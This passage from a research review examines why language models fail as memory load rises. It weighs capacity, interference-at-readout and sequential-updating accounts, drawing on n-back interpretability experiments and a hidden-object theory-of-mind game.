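In *Instruction Capacity*, Kutomanov (2026) tried to express a model's limit as a number of items. GPT-4o mini had to copy out a meaningless text made of short nouns while applying a list of replacement rules such as "lake -> stone". Each noun is a single token and no rule affects another, so adding a rule adds one unit of load without changing the kind of task. The experiment used up to 256 rules and texts of up to 10,240 words, and a program checked 642,430 replacements.

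Kutomanov estimates that GPT-4o mini can hold about 37–38 rules at 95% accuracy, give or take about six, and 44–46 at 50% accuracy. If every word in the text needs replacing, the estimates fall to 18–19 at 95% and about 30 at 50%. All four estimates are for the start of the answer to a short text, where conditions are otherwise easiest. Any capacity estimate therefore needs a stated task and accuracy threshold. Two models could even rank differently at the 95% and 50% thresholds if the accuracy of one declined more steeply.

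The figure also depends on how Kutomanov adds up the load. The calculation uses log-odds, the natural logarithm of the chance of a right replacement divided by the chance of a wrong one. Under the easiest conditions the log-odds are 18.8. Reaching 95% accuracy across all requests requires about 5.0, so the log-odds can fall by 13.8. Each new rule lowers them once for lengthening the list and again for its own place in it, and the combined reductions reach 13.8 at around the 37th rule.

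Adding the costs assumes that the rules share a single limited resource, which is what a capacity account has to establish. In the fitted model, the odds of any single replacement succeeding depend on the length of the list and the position of the one rule it uses, not on the summed costs of all the rules. Under the easiest conditions, the formulas give log-odds of about 16 for the last rule in a 37-rule list, which means almost certain success. Kutomanov states that the capacity is not the point at which an individual replacement's probability of success drops to 95%. The capacity figure is more useful for comparing models than as a count of rules in a store.

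The data do show a graded decline, with the log-odds falling by about 0.43 for each doubling of the list. But the number of rules was not the only factor. Given eight rules and a text with 64 distinct words, GPT-4o mini made nearly all the replacements correctly. It got only about half right when the same number of rules applied to a shorter text with just eight distinct words, all of which needed replacing.

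The model also lost its place in the text or stopped early in a third of the requests. This happened more often with longer texts and denser replacements, but the number of rules made no difference once length and density were equal. Performance on even this simple task therefore seems to have at least two separate limits.

Each replacement is one token, so it comes from a single forward pass. This makes the evidence more relevant than a score for a whole essay. But it is less direct than a first-token choice in Ackerman's game, because most replacements occur in the middle of a long answer, after many earlier passes have added words that the model can reread.

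### Several tasks at once

In *Exploring Working Memory Capacity in LLMs*, Hong, Cho and Kim (2025) placed up to six small tasks, such as reversing text or doing a calculation in words, before an ordinary question, such as how to cook pasta. Ratings of the answer to that question fell as they added tasks. Repeating the same task prompt until the input reached 10,000 tokens had little effect on the larger models. They conclude that the number and difficulty of tasks strain working memory more than input length does.

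This resembles Ackerman's contrast between belief changes and extra events, but it is weaker evidence about a forward pass. Hong and colleagues call their test a "single inference step", but they mean a single prompt, and the answers were long. Judge models rated the answers from 0 to 10. In many cases the model never answered the final question. Inserting rows of dots between the tasks raised the scores, partly because models then reached the final question more often. Extra dots do not free any space in a limited store, so some of the difficulty probably came from working through the list of tasks.

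The capacity view makes a clearer prediction when the second task is unrelated to the first. In *Extraneous Cognitive Load in Large Language Models*, Gupta, Liu and Zou (2026) had five open models solve a problem while also remembering three words, counting a keyword or doing arithmetic. Remembering the words did not lower accuracy on maths problems (88.3% without it and 88.5% with it), but counting lowered it by 6.1 points. On analogies, all three extra tasks lowered accuracy, by 4.2 to 6.5 points. Three words may be too few to fill a store, but mixing up the sentences of several maths problems lowered accuracy by 34.4 points without adding anything to remember. The models' replies also took more than one forward pass, because they had to complete both tasks.

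The closest thing to a proper trade-off test is an experiment in Dai and Fan's *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026). The main task was to count a row of identical items. No token in the row records the running total, so a model can't look it up as it can an earlier letter. Dai and Fan measured the longest row each model could usually count correctly, then measured again with a second task placed before the row. As a control, they replaced the second task with text that required little or no work.

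Claude Sonnet 5 could count about 95 items when counting was its only task. When it also had to follow a chain of pointers, in which each entry leads to another, its limit fell to about 63 in all five repetitions, compared with 85 to 88 for the control texts. For Gemini 3.7 Flash, applying a rule to a grid lowered the limit to 81% of normal, but one of the controls lowered it to 91%, too close to tell the two apart. Another task seemed to cut both models' limits by about a third in single runs, but the effect disappeared when Dai and Fan repeated it five times.

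The pointer result is what we would expect if the tasks shared a limited capacity, though Dai and Fan say it does not distinguish a shared resource from other kinds of interference between tasks. The result also does not isolate a single forward pass, because the models answered the second task before giving the count, and Gemini 3.7 Flash also reasons before it answers.

Dai and Fan's counting results also support the prediction of stable differences between models. Dai and Fan tested 16 models on 11 versions of the row, with different symbols and separators, and the choice of model accounted for 77% of the variation in the logarithm of the limit. But a model's limit could change with the separator. One model could count to 89 with commas between the items but only to 19 with section signs. The limit is also hard to interpret as a number of stored items, because a running total is one number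 however long the row is.

### What would reveal a store

The main objection to all this evidence is that accuracy can decline smoothly with load even if no store is filling up. A single attention head can produce such a curve. In the standard formula, each attention weight is proportional to the exponential of the position's score. Suppose the latest value of a key scores 5 points higher than each earlier value, and the head attends only to that key's values. The latest value then gets 75% of the weight with 50 earlier values, 60% with 100, 43% with 200 and 27% with 400. Each doubling lowers that share by 15 to 17 percentage points, much like the log-linear decline in Wang and Sun's experiment.

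Attention weight is limited in that each head has a fixed total to divide among tokens, but the head has that full total at every position. Looking up one key does not leave less attention for the next, so this limit would not make unrelated tasks compete.

A small change to the fixed-length experiment would give a better test. The prompt would list several keys that the model might have to report, present the usual stream, and then query only one of them, with a one-token answer. Listing more keys would increase the number the model has to keep ready, while the stream and the answer length stayed the same. If accuracy on the queried key still fell, the drop would be due to keeping the other keys ready.

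Even then, the model could ignore the advance notice and look up the requested value at the end. A stronger test would use information that the text never states, such as a character's belief and a running total. *A Dual-Task Paradigm to Investigate Sentence Comprehension Strategies in Language Models* (2026) recommends combining storage and processing demands within one model, because comparing differently built models is like comparing people with different capacities. For a nonthinking model, the experiment could work like this:

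1. Measure how many beliefs and how many running totals the model can handle separately.
2. Combine them in one story at several levels, from well below those limits to above them.
3. Include control stories with the same sentences about the totals, but tell the model at the start that it can ignore them.
4. Reveal only at the end whether the question concerns a belief or a total, and accept a one-token answer.

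If beliefs and totals share a limited store, then the more totals the model tracks, the fewer beliefs it should be able to track, and vice versa. This tradeoff should appear even though the two kinds of information are easy to tell apart, and it should largely disappear in the control stories. If only similar items interfere with each other, adding totals should have little effect on how well the model tracks beliefs. If the model is limited by its number of layers, accuracy should depend mainly on how many times each belief or total changes, because the network can process separate ones in parallel.

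## The case for interference at readout

A model could have every fact it needs and still answer wrongly because other facts interfere. On this view, when the question about the bag arrives, the network can retrieve both B's belief and the bag's contents, but it can also retrieve the beliefs and contents that later events replaced, and these push it toward a wrong answer. Each extra belief change would do harm by leaving behind another outdated fact about the same player and container. Extra events elsewhere in the room would matter less because the facts they leave behind are less similar to the answer. This explains the contrast Ackerman found at least as well as a limited store does.

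Most of the evidence comes from the n-back task, where researchers have compared interference with a rival explanation, that the model fails to find the right item.

### Attention that spreads too thinly

Gong and Zhang (2024) proposed this rival, now known as the precision account, in *Self-Attention Limits Working Memory Capacity of Transformer-Based Models*. They trained very small transformers, each with one layer, one attention head and no MLP, on n-back sequences of 24 letters. The head spread its attention almost evenly at the start of training, then gradually concentrated it on the letter n places back. The more attention the head gave to that letter, the more often the model was right, but accuracy still fell as n rose from 1 to 6.

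The attention weights also became more dispersed. Gong and Zhang measured this by entropy, the sum of −A·log A over all the weights A, which is zero when every position attends to a single position. They inferred that accuracy drops as n grows because the head becomes less able to single out the target.

*Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (2024) gives the precision account some mathematical support. It proves that if attention scores stay within a fixed range, the weight on every item must shrink in proportion to one over the number of items. This does not by itself explain why larger n is harder, because a 24-letter sequence contains the same number of items whether the target is one place back or six. The account needs a further assumption, such as that models distinguish neighbouring positions less sharply the further back they are.

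Model size is a second difficulty. When Gong and Zhang added a second layer or more heads, most of the resulting models scored above 95% at every n, with only slight declines, and real language models are far larger.

*Human-like Working Memory Interference in Large Language Models* (Xiong, Ji-An and colleagues, 2026) shows that a two-layer transformer can be trained to solve working memory tasks perfectly. Yet a diverse set of pretrained language models did worse as load increased, and their answers were biased by recent items and the statistics of the stimuli. The limit therefore comes from how models trained on ordinary text happen to do the task, not from the transformer design.

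According to Xiong and colleagues, these models encode several items in entangled representations and have to suppress the irrelevant ones to isolate the target, rather than copying the relevant item cleanly out of the text. Performance improved when the researchers suppressed information about the content of the stimuli.

A bias towards recent items does not settle the matter, though, because a head that cannot focus sharply would also attend to the target's neighbours. Knowing where the heads attend on the trials a model gets wrong would help.

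### Where the heads look when the answer is wrong

Gong examined this in 15 pretrained models from the Pythia, GPT-2 and Qwen2.5 families, with 70 million to 14 billion parameters. Each prompt contained an instruction, three solved sequences and a test sequence of 24 consonants, with the correct answer printed after every earlier letter. The model only had to predict the next mark, "m" for a match or "-" for none, so each decision came from one forward pass and an early mistake could not cause later ones. The study is therefore much better evidence about a single pass than most of the capacity experiments.

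Median d' (the gap between a model's average responses to matches and non-matches, in units of their spread) fell from 2.57 at n = 1 to 0.91 at n = 4 and 0.52 at n = 6. Errors clustered on lures, which are non-matches that repeat a letter from a nearby position. In the 2-back task, the last letter of "r, t, k, r" is a lure because it matches the letter three places back but not the one two places back. At n = 2, the models wrongly answered "match" to a median 79% of lures that were one place off, but to only 4% of other non-matches.

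To find the heads responsible, Gong ran each model on two sequences that differed only in the target letter, which flipped the correct answer. He then copied the output of one head from the first run into the second and measured how much the answer changed. At n = 2, the most important head recovered between 16% and 73% of the difference between the two runs, depending on the model.

If the precision account is right, these heads should attend to the wrong place when the model fails to report a match (a miss). In the median model, the top five heads attended to the wrong place on only 16% of misses at n = 2, 7% at n = 3 and 8% at n = 4. Gong also trained a classifier to read the answer from the heads' outputs. On roughly half the misses, the heads attended to the target but their output already favoured the wrong answer. On about a third, the output favoured the right answer but later layers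 failed to preserve it.

Qwen2.5-14B, the largest model, is an important exception to the pattern in the medians. Its top heads were off target on 68% of misses at n = 2 and 51% at n = 3. Five heads may reveal little about where this model attends, because larger models spread the task over more heads. Disabling the ten most important heads lowered d' by about 1.6 in the smallest Pythia models but by only 0.21 in Qwen2.5-14B. Even so, the claim that attention finds the target lacks support in the model closest in size to those that play Ackerman's game.

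On 91% to 96% of lure errors, a line next to the target, usually the lure's, received more attention than the target did, as the precision account predicts. Gong's explanation is that the heads attend to the last place the current letter appeared. Even on non-matches that the models answered correctly, the heads were on target only about a quarter of the time, so attending elsewhere doesn't by itself produce an error. The error would come from counting the letter as a match without checking how far back it was.

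That explanation requires the distance to be available inside the network, and it is. Gong trained a linear probe on the residual stream at the current letter to tell matches from lures. The score is the chance that a random match ranks above a random lure, so guessing scores 0.5. The probe scored 1.00 at n = 2 and 0.98 at n = 3, while the models' own preference for "match" scored 0.63 and 0.58. The probe also correctly classified a median 95% of the lures that the model had mistaken for matches at n = 2, and 86% at n = 3. The result also holds for Qwen2.5-14B, where the probe scored essentially 1 at both levels.

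The information is present, nearly intact, at the position where the model answers, so it's hard to call this a storage failure. But a successful probe does not show what the network does with the information. In *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs* (2026), for example, a probe could still decode a model's belief from its upper layers, although changing the belief there no longer steered the model's recommendation. Perhaps other letters interfere with the readout of the information about distance, or perhaps the models never learned to use it for this decision.

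### Sharpening attention or erasing letters

Gong therefore changed the networks' internal activity and measured the effect on d'. He sharpened a head by dividing its attention scores by 0.67, which widens the gaps between high and low scores. To suppress distractors, he found the 19 dimensions of the residual stream that encode which of the 20 letters is present, then halved the component in those dimensions at every layer for every earlier item except the target. This weakened the signal for which letter each distractor was while preserving the signal that an item was there.

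| Change to the network | Median change in d' |
|---|---|
| Sharpen the three most important heads | +0.05 |
| Flatten the same heads | −0.32 |
| Halve the letter identity of all distractors | +0.60 |
| Halve a random set of 19 dimensions instead | −0.03 |
| Remove the target's letter identity | −1.54 |
| Disable the ten most important heads | −0.93 |

Suppressing distractors helped in 42 of 43 combinations of model and n. In Qwen2.5-14B, it raised d' on the 3-back task from 1.60 to 3.38, well above the 2.42 the model reached on the 2-back task without suppression. The benefit tended to grow with model size. For comparison, Gong replicated Xiong and colleagues' intervention, which removes a single direction, and got a median gain of 0.11.

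The gap between 0.60 and 0.05 is striking, but the comparison is uneven. Sharpening adjusts three heads and uses no information about the answer, whereas suppression acts on the whole network and, as Gong acknowledges, requires the experimenter to know which letter is the target. Suppressing every other letter makes the model much less likely to confuse one of them with the target.

Suppression should also help if the precision account is right. Nearly all of the gain came from fewer false alarms. The median false-alarm rate fell from 23% to 9% at n = 2 and 3, while the hit rate stayed just above 80%. When the model gave a false alarm on a lure, the heads were mostly attending to that lure. Erasing the lure's letter keeps a head that attends to it from causing a false alarm, regardless of why the head attended there.

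Sharpening also does not repair every failure to locate the target, because it only amplifies the lead that some position already has. If a lure's score is 1 higher than the target's, the lure gets 2.7 times as much weight, and after sharpening it gets 4.4 times as much. *Attention at Absolute Zero* (2026) makes a related distinction among three ways attention fails on large inputs. Lowering the temperature (the number that divides the scores) to zero removes dispersion completely, but a network that ranks the items wrongly will still pick the wrong one.

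Gong's result does count against the original version of the precision account, in which the heads attend to the right positions but too diffusely. When he changed the temperature of every head, flattening attention gave the best d' in 19 of 30 cases and sharpening it did so in only 2. A fairer comparison would let both interventions use the correct answers, by forcing the important heads to attend to the target on lure trials and checking whether that removes as many false alarms as erasing the lures does.

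### The readout formula

Gong explains the difference between the interventions with a simple model of the decision. The network adds up evidence for "match", and the total has three parts. The signal contributes +s on matches and −s on non-matches. The letters of other items contribute something that varies from trial to trial, with variance σ_D². Everything else is noise, with variance σ_z². Then

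d' = (2s + β) / √(σ_D² + σ_z²)

where β is the distractors' average contribution on match trials minus their average contribution on non-match trials. Lures make β negative, because they occur on non-match trials and push towards "match". Distractors thus do damage twice, by narrowing the gap between the two kinds of trial and by widening the spread around each.

With invented values of s = 1.5, β = −1, σ_D² = 3 and σ_z² = 1, d' = (3 − 1)/√4 = 1. Halving all distractor content halves β and divides σ_D² by four, which raises d' to 2.5/√1.75, or about 1.9. If sharpening one head removes only a tenth of the distractor content, because other heads bring in the rest, β becomes −0.9, σ_D² becomes 2.43, and d' rises only to about 1.13. A random set of 19 dimensions overlaps very little with the letters, so removing it has almost no effect.

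Only attention moves information between positions, so distractor content can reach the answer only if some head attended to a distractor. The content may have come directly or through an earlier position that had already absorbed it. In that sense, interference also depends on where heads attend. The two accounts differ on whether the errors come from the heads that do the task or from the many others that carry recent letters forward for other purposes.

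The formula doesn't fully account for two findings. It predicts that erasing all distractor content would work best (with the invented numbers, d' would reach 3), but complete removal gave a median gain of only 0.46, less than the gain from half-strength removal. Erasure presumably damages something else that the network needs. The formula also doesn't include n, so it alone cannot explain why the task gets harder as n grows. The recency bias that Xiong and colleagues found suggests a reason, because the number of distractors more recent than the target rises from zero in the 1-back task to three in the 4-back task.

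### Why a second layer matters

The precision account does describe a real constraint on the one-layer network for which Gong and Zhang devised it. That network's output is a weighted average of letters, and its decision is a linear function of the output. If the weights are fixed, each letter adds a separate amount to the decision, and such a sum cannot test whether two letters are the same. If a current letter x adds f(x) and a target letter y adds g(y), the two matching pairs of the letters b and k total f(b) + g(b) + f(k) + g(k). The two mismatching pairs, b with k and k with b, have the same total, so matches cannot score higher than mismatches on average.

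So the comparison has to happen in the attention weights. A match with the current letter must either raise or lower the weight the head gives the target, and the network must detect that shift to make its decision. Here the target competes with every other position. To guarantee it 90% of the weight against 23 competitors, the head must score it at least 5.3 points higher than each of them. Gong confirmed that location alone is useless to these networks, as d' fell to about zero when he fixed the attention on exactly the right two positions.

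A two-layer network can avoid this problem. A head in the first layer copies the letter from n places back into the current position, so the second layer can compare the two letters without competition from the rest of the sequence. The two-layer networks Gong trained with learned position codes reached a d' between 6.4 and 7.2 at every n. Networks whose position code only favours nearby letters failed because they can't single out a particular distance.

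Even in the one-layer networks, dispersion did not explain the decline. If it did, the head's margin for the right position over its neighbours should shrink as n grows. Instead, the margin rose from 4.5 at n = 1 to 6.7 at n = 5 before dropping to 3.6 at n = 6. It also did not predict which networks made errors on lures.

Gong also trained recurrent networks, which cannot look back at the text and must carry everything forward in a state of fixed size. One type, the LSTM, solved the task at every n with a state of 512 numbers. With 32 numbers, its d' fell from 8.2 at n = 1 to 1.8 at n = 6. The decline disappears when the state is larger, as expected if storage is the limit. Pretrained transformers differ from the small LSTM because a probe can still read the information they fail to use.

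### From letters to beliefs

If the same thing happens in the hidden-object game, a model should be able to report what B believes and yet choose the wrong action. Claude Opus 4.6 did this in Ackerman's tests. The gap between its reports and its actions could be a counterpart to Gong's probe, with a verbal question in place of a classifier.

However, interference cannot explain all of that gap, because the gap also appears when there is no competing information. In one of Ackerman's scenarios, C puts an orange in the bag, B leaves, and then C leaves. The orange is the only object in the story, and nobody moves it afterward. Claude Opus 4.6, answering without reasoning, still gave up half a point to tell B about the orange.

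Seven of the weakest models in Ackerman's control tests averaged 78.6% when asked what B believed. They averaged only 50.2% on True vs False Belief when given a list that stated every player's epistemic state, with no events to confuse them. Their difficulty, too, must lie largely in getting from a belief to an action.

*SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) found a similar gap in two-sentence stories. In one, a can of Pringles contains mouldy chips, and Mary carries it to the supermarket checkout. Leading models were more than 95% accurate at judging whether characters like Mary knew about the problem. When they had to predict what the character would do next, the accuracy of several models, including GPT-5, dropped by at least 30%. Two-sentence stories contain hardly any outdated information, so a model's poor use of a correct belief does not by itself show interference.

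Interference is more plausible as an explanation of the added difficulty of belief changes. The closest analogue is Wang and Sun's task, in which most wrong answers were values that a later update had replaced. GPT-4o Mini, one of the weaker models Ackerman tested, made similar errors. It named B's false belief correctly only 16% of the time, and whenever it was wrong, it named the object actually in the container. These errors fit interference from the actual contents, but a model that always names the latest object would make the same ones.

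Nearly all errors in the game involved the wrong kind of action, not the wrong object, so outdated objects do not seem to have displaced the current one. If there was interference, it must have affected the judgment of whether B was mistaken.

Research on how models track beliefs internally suggests that interference at readout could happen. In *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*, Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026) studied mainly Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. They found that one population of attention heads in the middle layers tracks whether a representation differs from the current state of the world, and that another in later layers retrieves the answer. *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (2026) reports that a believed colour and a true colour occupy the same kind of slot, and that routing keeps them apart. Two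 values in a common format should be easy to confuse if the routing fails. Neither finding shows that old beliefs actually interfere with retrieval as they accumulate.

The step from letters to beliefs is large because the network has to infer beliefs, and it may get the inference wrong before readout begins. Gong's models date from 2019 to 2024 and are much smaller than current commercial systems. *Backward Digit Span Benchmarks Working Memory in LLMs* tested 15 newer frontier models and found that they recalled digits almost perfectly in order, but their accuracy fell sharply when they had to reverse them. This behavioural evidence fits interference during manipulation but doesn't show that interference caused the errors. Ackerman's belief questions covered only the standard scenarios, so they don't show whether models can still report B's belief after several changes.

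Precision might also fail again in tasks with more items to keep apart. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, studied how nine models of 2 to 72 billion parameters answer questions such as "Who loves pie?" after a list of people and foods. One mechanism finds the answer by its place in the list. With 20 groups, this mechanism worked well for the first and last groups. In the middle it became diffuse, often pointed to a neighbouring group, and accounted for only about 20% of the behaviour of the model they examined most closely. Other mechanisms, which use the words themselves, made up for much of this. The game has only four players and three containers, but a long story repeats the same names and objects many times, which may make it harder to pick out the right event from the words alone.

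### Testing interference in the game

Researchers could adapt Gong's suppression experiment to an open model whose activations they can edit. Suppose B puts an apple in the bag and leaves. While A watches, D moves the apple to the box, puts a brick in the bag, moves the brick to the basket and puts the apple back in the bag. B's belief has become false and then true again, so A should pass. In a second version, D ends by putting a ball in the bag instead of returning the apple, so A should tell B. The brick's earlier time in the bag doesn't affect the right answer in either version.

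The experiment would blur the identity of the brick in the two sentences that mention it and leave everything else unchanged. If outdated contents interfere with the decision, the model should separate the two stories better. The improvement should be much smaller in control stories where D only moves the brick between the box and the basket, because the brick never competes with the apple as the bag's contents. Blurring random dimensions should have no effect, while blurring the identity of the apple that B saw should make the model much worse at separating the stories.

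Researchers should score the model's relative preference for Tell over Pass and convert it to d', as Gong did with matches. A nonthinking model may choose Tell in both stories but prefer it more strongly when B is mistaken, a difference that d' would show but accuracy would not.

Objects may be the wrong thing to erase, because models usually name the right one. The intermediate conclusion that B is mistaken could be lingering instead. A second version of the experiment would therefore look for the direction that encodes this conclusion, starting with the outputs of the middle-layer heads that Sahin and colleagues identified, and suppress it at the sentences where it was only temporarily true. The rival intervention would force attention onto the events that settle the answer, and their later retrieval heads would be natural candidates for it.

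*Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) offers some guidance on where in the network to intervene. In Llama-3-70B, the token that names what an object contains also carries tags for the character and object it belongs to, and exchanging these tags in layers 33 to 38 redirected the model's answer. But each object in the paper's stories received its contents only once, so no fact went out of date. The relevant layers may differ when the same container changes hands repeatedly.

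A cruder method is to stop the question and answer tokens from attending to a chosen part of the story. *Beyond Belief Nesting* (2026) did this in Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3-32B to find out which passages an answer depends on. Hiding the sentences about the brick would be easy, but the question and answer tokens could still use any information from those sentences that later ones already carry.

Suppressing the brick would not by itself distinguish interference from a limited store, since erasing it might also free up room. To help distinguish them, researchers could train a probe at the final position to read whether B is mistaken, then apply it to the trials where the model chose wrongly. If the errors come from interference at readout, the probe should still succeed on those trials, even after many belief changes. If it fails, and probes cannot read B's belief and the bag's contents separately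 either, the network has probably lost the information or never finished working it out.

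## The case for a limit on sequential updating

Suppose a model follows the hidden-object game by keeping a running record. When D empties the bag while B is away, the record changes from "B is right" to "B is mistaken", and when D puts the apple back, it changes again. Each update depends on the result of the previous one, and a forward pass cannot perform more sequential updates than it has layers. On this view, extra belief changes reduce accuracy because they require more steps. This explanation fits Ackerman's design better than a limited store does, since the extra changes add steps without adding anything to remember.

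The limit might be part of the architecture, in which case no training would remove it. Or the model might have enough layers to carry out a good procedure, but training has produced one that breaks down after a few updates. Mathematical work on transformers supports the architectural explanation less than one might expect.

### What a fixed number of layers can compute

*Olmo Hybrid* (2026) defines state tracking as working out the state of the world after a sequence of actions, given the starting state. In the standard hard case, a shell game, five objects sit in five boxes and a series of instructions such as "swap boxes 2 and 5" rearranges them. No single instruction is enough to determine where an object ends up. *What Formal Languages Can Transformers Express?* (2023) compares the task to interpreting "the child of the enemy of Ann", where each relation leads from one person to another.

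In 2023 Merrill and Sabharwal proved that a transformer with a fixed number of layers, answering without writing out intermediate steps, can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰. Circuits of fixed depth can solve these problems with a reasonable number of gates, where a gate switches on if enough of its inputs are on. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) shows that making the network wider as the text grows helps only if the width grows faster than any polynomial. Adding layers in proportion to the logarithm of the text's length probably does help.

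The shell game belongs to the class NC¹, whose circuits can grow deeper logarithmically with input length. This depth lets them merge instructions in pairs, combining eight rearrangements into one in three rounds. According to *M²RNN* (2026), the five-object version is as hard as any problem in NC¹, while tracking whether a single switch is on or off remains in TC⁰.

So a fixed-depth transformer cannot play shell games of unlimited length if TC⁰ and NC¹ are different classes, which nobody has proved. *On the Computational Complexity of Structural Generalization* (2026) still treated this as a standard assumption in July 2026. In November, Anthropic released a computer-checked proof of a related separation between two classes of algebraic computation. But according to *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), a post by the computer scientist Lance Fortnow on the blog Computational Complexity, the result provides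 no technique for separating traditional complexity classes such as TC⁰ and NC¹.

We would learn little about Ackerman's results by settling the conjecture. The theorem concerns sequences that grow without limit, but Ackerman's stories contain a handful of events. Merging even 1,000 rearrangements takes only ten rounds, and large models have dozens of layers.

### The game as an algorithm

The game is also an easier kind of problem than the shell game, because its events overwrite what came before. Regardless of earlier events, "D puts a ball in the bag" determines what is in the bag, and "B leaves the room" determines where B is. *Olmo Hybrid* contrasts state tracking with recall, in which the answer already appears in the text. The game is much closer to recall.

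If B leaves only once, two lookups are enough to find B's belief. The network finds the point where B left, then the last event before it that changed the bag. This recipe can fail if B comes and goes:

| Event | Is B in the room? | Contents of the bag | What B thinks is in the bag |
|---|---|---|---|
| C puts an apple in the bag | yes | apple | apple |
| B leaves the room | no | apple | apple |
| D moves the apple from the bag to the box | no | nothing | apple |
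| D puts a ball in the bag | no | ball | apple |
| B enters the room | yes | ball | apple |
| B leaves the room | no | ball | apple |

The last change to the bag before B's final departure put a ball there. But B was outside when it happened and could not see into the bag on returning. A correct procedure therefore has to check whether B was present at each change:

1. At every event, look back to B's latest entry or exit to determine whether B is in the room.
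2. At the end, find the latest event that changed the bag while B was in the room. It gives the contents B believes in.
3. Find the latest event that changed the bag at all. It gives the actual contents.
4. Compare the two. Tell B if they differ, and pass if they match.

A transformer can carry out step 1 for all the events in parallel, and separate attention heads can carry out steps 2 and 3 at the same time, so the procedure is no deeper for twenty transitions than for two. If B comes back and sees D take the apple out of the box, B can infer that the apple is no longer in the bag, so the network must also check whether B later saw it somewhere else. This check adds a fixed amount of work, however many transitions there are.

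So the architecture does not make the load effect inevitable. A story with more transitions gives each lookup more candidates, and attention may pick the wrong one, but that would be a retrieval failure rather than a shortage of layers.

A learned limit remains possible. Because the question comes last, the network has to run step 1 for every player. The two-lookup recipe is enough for the Sally-Anne story, so a network trained mostly on similar stories may never have had to learn a better method. Alternatively, the network may have learned to update its record one change at a time, using several layers for each change. Its usable depth could then be far smaller than its number of layers, as the question about the performer of "Imagine" suggests.

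Adding swaps to the game could help distinguish these possibilities. An instruction such as "D swaps whatever is in the bag with whatever is in the box" names no object, so its effect depends on what the containers held before. Swaps should be about as hard as ordinary moves if models already update one change at a time, but much harder if they rely on lookups.

### Counting the states in a scenario

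Huang, La Malfa and colleagues (2024), in *A Notion of Complexity for Theory of Mind via Discrete World Models*, propose a way to count how much a story requires a solver to track. The complexity of a question about some object is

T(object) + τ · Σ T(other objects)

where T is the number of times something changes. The "object" can be a belief, and an agent's departure counts as a change to that agent's belief because the agent can no longer observe what happens. Changes to everything else count for less, since the solver only has to recognise that they are irrelevant. Huang and colleagues set the discount τ between 0.05 and 0.2.

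Take the two matched stories used earlier to explain transition load. After B sees an apple go into the bag and leaves, D either moves the apple to the box and back (the apple story) or puts a brick in the box and then moves it to the basket (the brick story). To choose an action, a model has to track both the contents of the bag and B's belief about them. At least one of these changes at all four events of the apple story, but only at the first two of the brick story. With τ = 0.1, and leaving out the other players' beliefs, the counts are:

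| What the model must do | Apple story | Brick story |
|---|---|---|
| Choose whether to tell B | 4 + 0.1 × 2 = 4.2 | 2 + 0.1 × 3 = 2.3 |
| Name what B thinks is in the bag | 2 + 0.1 × 5 = 2.5 | 2 + 0.1 × 4 = 2.4 |

The apple story is therefore harder by this measure, consistent with Ackerman, although the two stories have the same number of events. The measure also implies that the extra transitions should make almost no difference when a model only has to name B's belief, because nothing D does changes what B thinks. Nobody has tested this prediction in the game.

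Huang and colleagues found that four models made more errors on the more complex of five theory-of-mind benchmarks. But five benchmarks are few, they differ in many other ways, and the models wrote out their reasoning before answering. The complexity measure also counts every change, whereas the lookup procedure skips most of them. We would expect errors to rise with the count if models update step by step, but also if each outdated state interferes with the answer.

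### How models handle repeated updates

The most direct evidence on whether real models update step by step comes from a simpler task that doesn't involve beliefs. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (Tang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gave models short texts about seven boxes. Sentences such as "Put the watch into Box 1" and "Remove the jar from Box 2" changed the boxes' contents, and the model then had to complete "Box 1 contains the".

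If CodeLlama-13B had kept a running record, its activations at the end of the text should have encoded where every object was. Probes for these locations were right less than 30% of the time for objects the text had mentioned, against a chance level of about 12%. Probes for whether an object was in the box being asked about were right nearly 90% of the time, against a chance level of about 50%. The model seems to have gathered the relevant information only once the question specified the box.

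The model could still have worked through that box's changes in order, one layer after another. If so, probes should have found the box's earlier contents in earlier layers and its final contents in later ones. Tang and colleagues found no such progression and concluded that the model collects the relevant information in parallel. They contrast this with small models that other researchers trained on permutations, which do combine changes across layers. They suspect the difference arises because their sentences name the objects, as the sentences in Ackerman's game do.

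This counts against the idea that extra transitions use up layers, but it is less decisive than it might seem because the probes were linear and could have missed information in a more complicated format. The evidence is also limited to models with between 2 and 70 billion parameters, and to box contents, which are easier to follow than beliefs.

A parallel procedure can still fail as changes accumulate. Tang and colleagues found that the models handle removal by tagging the object, which makes them less likely to name it for any box. The researchers predicted and confirmed errors caused by this shortcut, and cancelling the tag partly fixed them. If models treat "D moves the apple from the bag to the box" in a similar way, the tag might persist after D has put the apple back. The model would then tend to treat B's true belief as false and waste half a point telling B about the apple. Performance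 would fall with more transitions because of the faulty shortcut, not a lack of depth.

Results differ for arithmetic, because each update modifies a value instead of replacing it. *WMIP* (Hou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gave 18 models the scores of three people and a list of changes. In one item, Leo starts with 15 points, receives 2 from Carol, then loses 2 and then 3, which leaves 12. The models had at most 16 tokens for their answer, which left little room for written steps. They got 84.9% of single-step problems right but only 31.7% of problems with three to seven updates. With 50 or more updates, no model exceeded 10%.

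Accuracy on the shorter lists fell from 52.4% when one update affected the person asked about to 18.2% when four or more did. A follow-up test asked for a person's score after the first, second or third update in the same list, so the amount of text stayed the same. Average accuracy fell from 53.3% to 36.4% to 30.0%. A limit on the number of sequential steps would produce this pattern, but some of the errors came from picking the wrong moment. Of the wrong answers about the score after the second update, 47 gave the score after the first and 19 gave the final one.

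The token limit also makes the averages understate the models' underlying ability. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored zero on the 60 main problems because it started writing out steps and ran out of tokens each time. GPT-5.2 with reasoning switched off got 56 of the 60 right, but only 21 of 140 problems with 10 to 100 updates.

Even here, a transformer could in principle compute the total in one pass, because the order of gains and losses doesn't affect it and fixed-depth (TC⁰) circuits can add a long list of numbers. If the models fail, they have not learned a computation that their architecture allows.

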